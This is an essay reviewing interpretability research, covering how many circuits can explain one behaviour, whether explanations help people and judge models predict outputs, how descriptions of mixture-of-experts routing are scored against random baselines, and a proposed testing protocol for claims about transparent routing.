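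Training on noisy inputs reduced the number of perfect circuits but increased the total number of interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also trained other small networks on noisy inputs to compare network sizes, and none had exactly one interpretation. Many circuits can therefore match the full network equally well under noise and still support incompatible explanations.

XOR has only four noiseless inputs, which allows many different explanations. Networks that learned up to four logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons. A language model performs far more tasks and has far more components, so we can't tell from these trends how many explanations it would allow.

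Yavuz found a similar problem in language models. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the full group of 12 neurons reversed the margin, two non-overlapping subsets could each reverse it. Showing that 12 neurons change an answer therefore does not show that all 12 are necessary, or that no other neurons could change it.

Méloux and colleagues note that multiple explanations may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model. Multiple explanations are a more serious problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses.

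### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Two different circuits may each capture part of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in a simple copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. It should continue with the target. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a mixture of all four. They ran a circuit search three times for each condition in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

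The searches produced quite different circuits. In the largest model, two searches on the same frequency band shared on average only 38.5% of the edges found by either one, and searches on different bands shared 36.6%. But a circuit from one search worked almost equally well on the data from another search on the same band. Edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band also helped on the other bands, providing 81–97% of the benefit they had on their own band.

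Makou and colleagues then swapped hidden states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, at the layer where swapping worked best, the model gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, this layer was always in the last quarter of the network. By then, the hidden state may already contain the finished answer, in which case the swap would be weak evidence of how the model found it.

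Their positive control is more convincing. They trained small models to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorised word after another. Using separate interventions, they confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks. The circuits found by the search overlapped by 79% within a task and 21% between tasks, and edges specific to one task did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms when they exist.

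Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a different conclusion. Mahale kept the model and task fixed (GPT-2 small choosing the right name to complete a sentence) and varied the analyst's choices, such as the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour occurs mainly in early layers (41%), and the next most common was that it occurs mainly in late layers (28%).

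To test whether these circuits were interchangeable, Mahale checked whether they succeeded on the same examples. They agreed about 60% of the time, but circuits that are each right fairly often will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here the observed agreement was 0.603, and the reported kappa of about 0.015 implies a chance agreement of about 0.597. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

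The papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compare circuits of different quality. In the four larger models, every circuit from Makou and colleagues recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and average accuracy was as low as 51% at some circuit sizes. Circuits that barely perform a task can differ without representing different mechanisms. Mahale also relied on fast search methods that estimate each edge's importance. When Makou and colleagues tried one of these methods at the same circuit size as their main method, the resulting circuits were at most 15% accurate in the larger models.

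Poor circuits don't fully explain the low agreement, since kappa stayed below 0.05 even at circuit sizes where accuracy reached 95%. But kappa only measures whether circuits fail on the same examples. Two accurate circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different examples because each leaves out different minor edges.

Makou and colleagues' circuits might not pass this test either. Pairs of them agreed on 78–93% of examples in the larger models, which is close to the 79–92% that independent errors would produce, since the circuits were on average 88–96% accurate on their own bands. A more direct test would be whether values from one accurate circuit can replace the corresponding values in another.

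Mahale's evidence comes from one model and one task, and a planned replication has not yet been run. With circuit size held constant, two analyses led to different conclusions 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches found real structure. Still, both papers give good reason not to treat the result of a single search as the model's mechanism.

### Circuit stability across subtasks

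Stability inside a model may be more informative when the inputs differ in substance. Makou and colleagues report that Sun (2025) compared circuits across inputs and found that their stability predicts how well a model generalises. For example, if a model uses the same circuit to add two-digit and three-digit numbers, it may have learned a general procedure that will also work for four digits. If it uses unrelated circuits, it may have learned a separate trick for each length.

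This is a more demanding use of stability than a synonym test because it yields a falsifiable prediction about new problems. But the prediction is only about where the model will succeed, so a researcher would still have to work out what the stable circuit computes.

Makou and colleagues object that Sun did not test whether differences between circuits reflected differences in function. In their largest model, repeated searches on the same kind of input shared less than 40% of their edges, so a circuit can look unstable just because the search is noisy. Researchers can correct for this by comparing the overlap between repeated searches on one subtask with the overlap between subtasks. In the copying task, these were 38.5% and 36.6%, which gives little reason to suspect separate mechanisms. In the positive control, they were 79% and 21%, which gives a strong reason to suspect them.

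## Testing whether people can use the explanation

A causally correct explanation, such as a list of the 1,000 connections in Elimadi's circuit, can still be impossible to follow. Researchers measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model will do.

### Predicting a model's answers

In forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. But the explanation can reveal that output. For example, anyone who reads "eating a hamburger with friends is fun" can guess that the model chose "have fun" without learning how it chose.

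Counterfactual simulation makes this harder by changing the input. The participant sees the original question and the model's answer, and predicts its answer to a changed question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the predictions without and with an explanation as

*ŷ*₁ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *x*′) and *ŷ*₂ = *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x*′).

Here *x* is the original input, *y* is the model's answer to it, *x*′ is the changed input, *e* is the explanation and *P* is the person or program making the prediction. The value of the explanation is the gain in accuracy from *ŷ*₁ to *ŷ*₂. Researchers can test the same people twice or use a separate control group that sees no explanation. A control group is safer, because people tested twice may improve just from having already thought about the question.

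People can predict much of what a model does without any explanation. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows all the correct answers will predict 90% of its outputs. Robust models are even easier to predict on reworded questions. If synonyms change a model's answer only 5% of the time, a participant who always guesses that the answer will stay the same will be right 95% of the time, knowing only that the model is stable. A useful test therefore needs changes to the question that often alter the model's answer.

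Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran such a test on yes/no questions. They made several variants of each question, for example changing "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" to "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?". The study with people used 50 questions with seven variants each. Hong and Roth told participants to predict GPT-4's answer, not to give their own. They report that explanations made both people and language-model judges more accurate. The average gain was about 31 percentage points for a weaker judge model and about 15 for a stronger one.

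Some of the judges' gain may come from guessing more often. Hong and Roth also tracked how often judges guessed at all, which suggests that judges could decline to guess and that declining lowered their accuracy scores. This would explain why the weaker judge, without explanations, scored only 40.5% on one type of yes/no question, where coin flips would score 50%. For example, a judge that guesses on half the questions and gets 80% of its guesses right scores 40% overall. If explanations lead it to guess on 90% of the questions, its score rises to 72%, even though it still gets only 80% of its guesses right.

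The type of explanation made little difference. A chain of thought improved the judges' predictions by 30.2 and 14.9 points, and a justification written after the answer improved them by 31.5 and 15.6. A justification written afterward can't have helped produce the answer, so an explanation can help someone predict a model without describing how it reached its answer. It might, for example, reveal a fact the model will use again.

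*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five language models, from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted how a model would behave when its prompt changed. They predicted no better with explanations from two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, than with the transcript alone. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

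The two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't contradict each other. In both, explanations helped stronger predictors less. A weak language model's improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much explanations would help a person who can already predict the explained model fairly well. The second study used only language models as predictors, so it doesn't show whether people would have benefited.

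### Scoring descriptions of experts

Researchers can test descriptions of a model's parts in a similar way. If someone describes an expert as handling month names, the description should predict when the router picks that expert. Herbst and colleagues automated the whole process:

1. They found 20 passages in which an expert had its largest effect, measured by the length of the vector it added to a token's hidden state.
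2. A language model read the passages, along with the three tokens the expert promoted most at its peaks, and wrote a one-sentence description.
3. A language model in a separate role read the description and 20 other passages. The expert was active in ten of them, and other experts from the same layer were active in the other ten.
4. The researchers compared its guesses with the truth.

They scored the guesses with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses:

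F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

Herbst and colleagues did this for every expert in 14 layers of three models, and most experts scored above 0.8. One expert, for example, specialised in closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and that MoE models are inherently interpretable at the level of experts.

An F1 score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that calls every passage active scores 0.67 on a test with ten active and ten inactive passages. The score also depends on the proportion of active passages. A judge that recognises 90% of active passages and wrongly flags 20% of inactive ones scores 0.86 on that test, but only 0.59 with 15 active and 85 inactive passages, which is closer to how often a router picks a given expert.

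*RouterInterp* describes a test with this 15-to-85 balance, in which calling every passage active scores 0.26. The researchers applied the method from Herbst and colleagues to two models, and its descriptions averaged 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 for OLMoE-1B-7B. Descriptions based on SAE features scored higher, at 0.49 and 0.60. The researchers warn against comparing these scores directly with the original ones, because their judge was also stricter and the original test took its active passages from those where an expert was most active.

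The high and low scores can both be right. The high scores are evidence that the descriptions fit the cases where an expert activates most strongly, while the low scores are evidence that they don't predict its ordinary selection well. A paper about stable routes needs descriptions that predict ordinary selections, since these make up the route.

Herbst and colleagues also tested descriptions on new sentences written to match them. For example, according to its description, one expert should become active at the last "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". Across 30 experts, the described expert was usually among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. This is good evidence for the descriptions, but the researchers measured each expert's contribution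 without removing the expert, so the model might have produced the same word without it.

### From a judge model to a person

*RouterInterp* tested whether people apply its descriptions the same way its judge model does. Two people and the model each judged 150 passages, using descriptions of 25 experts in one layer of gpt-oss-20b. The people agreed with each other on 81% of passages and with the model on 86%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.49 between the two people and 0.60 between the people and the model. On this small sample, people used a single description about as consistently as the model did.

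But a person could agree with the judge model and still often be wrong about which expert the router picks, because the judge's F1 in that layer was only about 0.46.

A judge model also reads one description at a time, whereas a person trying to follow a route needs many. gpt-oss-20b has 768 experts, 32 in each of its 24 layers. The descriptions can be hard to remember because each draws on up to 45 features that may have little in common. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. Even someone who predicted every expert correctly would still have to work out what the model will answer.

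### Scores for models that have learned nothing

A high score for a description could come from the text or the architecture rather than from anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) checked this by training SAEs on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model described each SAE feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated the feature.

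The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance.

These results make sense if many features respond to single words. A random network can't understand the word "and", but it starts from the same embedding each time the word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to it, and a language model can easily describe that feature. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the average score did not reflect. Features in the random networks were concentrated on fewer distinct tokens than those in the trained networks. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract.

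Heap and colleagues tested SAE features, not experts, but the same thing could happen with routes. If a random router treated each occurrence of a word similarly, a language model could accurately describe an expert as "selected for 'and', 'river' and 'blue'". Trained routers seem to do more than respond to particular words. In *RouterInterp*, a list of the 100 tokens that most often occurred with each expert scored 0.30 for gpt-oss-20b, barely above the 0.26 for calling every passage active. Even so, a paper that reports scores for its experts should also report them for an untrained copy of the model.

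### Reading named concepts from routing

Researchers can also study how much a model uses all its experts together, without describing each one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Trace*, used these statistics to reconstruct 64 readings of a model's internal state. They first measured the readings from hidden states, using a method that finds which words a state could lead the model to produce later. They grouped similar word directions into 64 axes, then gave the axes names such as "caution", "arithmetic" and "constraint". The "caution" reading can be high even if the model has not written the word.

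They then fitted a linear regression to predict the 64 readings from routing alone. For gpt-oss-20b, the inputs were the usage of each of the 32 experts in three layers, plus one number per layer for how evenly the router spread its weight. On held-out questions, the median correlation between predicted and actual readings ranged from 0.69 to 0.86 across eight model settings. The squared correlations range from 0.48 to 0.74, so routing accounted for roughly half to three-quarters of the variation in a typical axis. When they shuffled the routing records, the correlation fell to about zero.

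Routing therefore carries much information about these readings, but the names are less reliable. Only 16 of the 64 axes had readings that rose sharply when related words appeared in the text. Another 26 mostly marked the kind of text, such as digits or non-English words. Two axes had names that differed only in the capitalization of "intersection", but they had opposite relationships with whether the model solved the problem. A person who relied on the names would confuse them. Chen and colleagues call single-word names unreliable and interpret each axis by its whole group of related words.

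They did make one successful prediction from an axis's meaning. When they raised the router scores of experts linked to splitting a problem into cases, the model began writing "Case" headings repeatedly, up to 100 in one run. An equally strong edit to unrelated experts produced no such headings in 160 runs. Both edits reduced accuracy by about the same amount, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the first edit had a specific effect.

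Chen and colleagues also used the readings to pick one of 64 attempts at a maths problem. With gpt-oss-20b, random picks were right 57.5% of the time, picks based on the hidden-state readings 62.5%, and picks based on routing 60.1%. However, 64 principal components, axes chosen only to capture variation in the hidden states, picked answers about as well as the named axes. An audit rated 51 of the named axes as highly readable, compared with 32 of the principal components. Since a program can do about as well with axes that are harder to read, its success is not evidence that people could use the names.

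*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the kind of reasoning a model is doing is readable from its router at individual tokens. "Readable" here means that a trained classifier can recover the kind of reasoning. The classifier also uses the scores of experts that the router did not select. A record of the expert path does not include those scores.

### A model built to be interpretable

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, tried to design a model that is easier to interpret. They began with small non-MoE models trained on records of chess games, because the true state of the board is known at every move. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that predicted it best, then averaged the F1 scores of these neurons. A model with a wide hidden layer scored 0.53, while a narrower model with an SAE attached and a similar total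 number of parameters scored 0.45.

This score needs no judge model, but it favours wide layers because the best of a larger pool tends to score higher even by chance. The wide layer had 8,192 neurons, while the SAE had 4,096 features. Testing an untrained network of the same width would show how large this effect is. Chance probably isn't the whole explanation, since Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

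The pilot suggested that models are easier to interpret when they have many neurons but activate few at a time. Yang and colleagues built an MoE model, MoE-X, on this principle. Its router prefers the experts that it expects to have the fewest active neurons, which it estimates as

*D* × Φ(μ/σ).

*D* is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. With 1,000 neurons, an expert with μ/σ = −1 would have about 159 active and one with μ/σ = 0 would have 500, so the router would rank the first higher. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is more interpretable than SAE-based approaches.

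These scores evaluate neurons, not routes. MoE-X routes a token to an expert because few neurons there are expected to become active, which may or may not reflect what the token means. The routes could therefore be hard to interpret even if they were stable and the neurons were readable.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a paper reports that swapping a word for a synonym leaves the top expert in one layer unchanged 94% of the time, and concludes that this stable routing makes the model's reasoning transparent. The result supports only the claim that routing in that layer is stable under synonym swaps. Five further tests could support stronger claims. The numbers in the table are invented, and researchers should set their own thresholds before they see the results.

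| Test | Passing result | Failing result | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route sensitivity | 60% of changes in meaning alter the route | 7% alter it | In this layer, routes respond more to meaning than to wording |
| Comparison with random routers | The trained router scores 0.54 and the best random router 0.15 | The best random router scores 0.50 | Training made the router follow meaning |
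| Descriptions tested on unseen text | F1 of 0.70, against 0.35 for an untrained copy | F1 of 0.40, against 0.35 | The descriptions predict which experts the router picks |
| Intervention predicted in advance | The predicted change occurs on 78% of prompts, against 12% for a sham edit | It occurs on 15%, against 12% | Routes affect answers in the way the descriptions imply |
| Prediction by people | 75% correct with the explanation, 60% without | 61% with it, 60% without | People can use the routes to predict answers to such questions |

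To measure route sensitivity, the researchers replace one word in each sentence, as in the synonym test, but choose a word that changes the meaning. For example, they might replace "overseas" with "local", where the synonym test used "foreign". Consistency plus sensitivity minus 1 is 0.54 for the passing result and 0.01 for the failing one.

The researchers calculate the same score for 20 randomly weighted routers that take the model's hidden states as input. If any of them reaches 0.50, the paper should make its claim about the hidden states instead. A hash router would be too easy to beat because it scores zero on single-word replacements.

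The researchers write a description of each expert from one set of texts and test it on a separate set, in which the expert is active about as often as in normal use. They then write and test new descriptions for a copy of the model with random weights. If the scores for the two models are similar, the descriptions may reflect little more than which words appear in the text.

Researchers can also test whether the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention. For the prompt "The firm closed its overseas offices, so the staff who lost their jobs lived", the model should favour "abroad". Before running the test, the researchers write down their prediction that sending "overseas" through the experts that normally process "local" will shift the model towards "nearby". The sham edit sends the word through other experts that the model uses equally often. If the descriptions passed the previous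 test but this prediction fails, the routes may reflect the word's meaning but have little effect on the answer.

The researchers randomly assign 200 people to two equal groups. Everyone sees the original questions and the model's answers, and one group also sees the routes and the descriptions of the experts. Each person predicts the model's answers to 20 changed yes/no questions. The model's answer changes for half of them, so always predicting the original answer scores 50%.

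If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 12 × √(2/100), or about 1.7 points. A 15-point gain would be clear evidence of an effect, but a one-point gain could easily be chance. A third group could see routes taken from unrelated questions. If this group did as well as the group shown the real routes, the gain would have come from something other than the routes' content, such as participants taking more care.

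If a model passed the first four tests and failed this one, it would have meaningful routes that affect its answers, but the paper would not have shown that these routes make its reasoning transparent to people.
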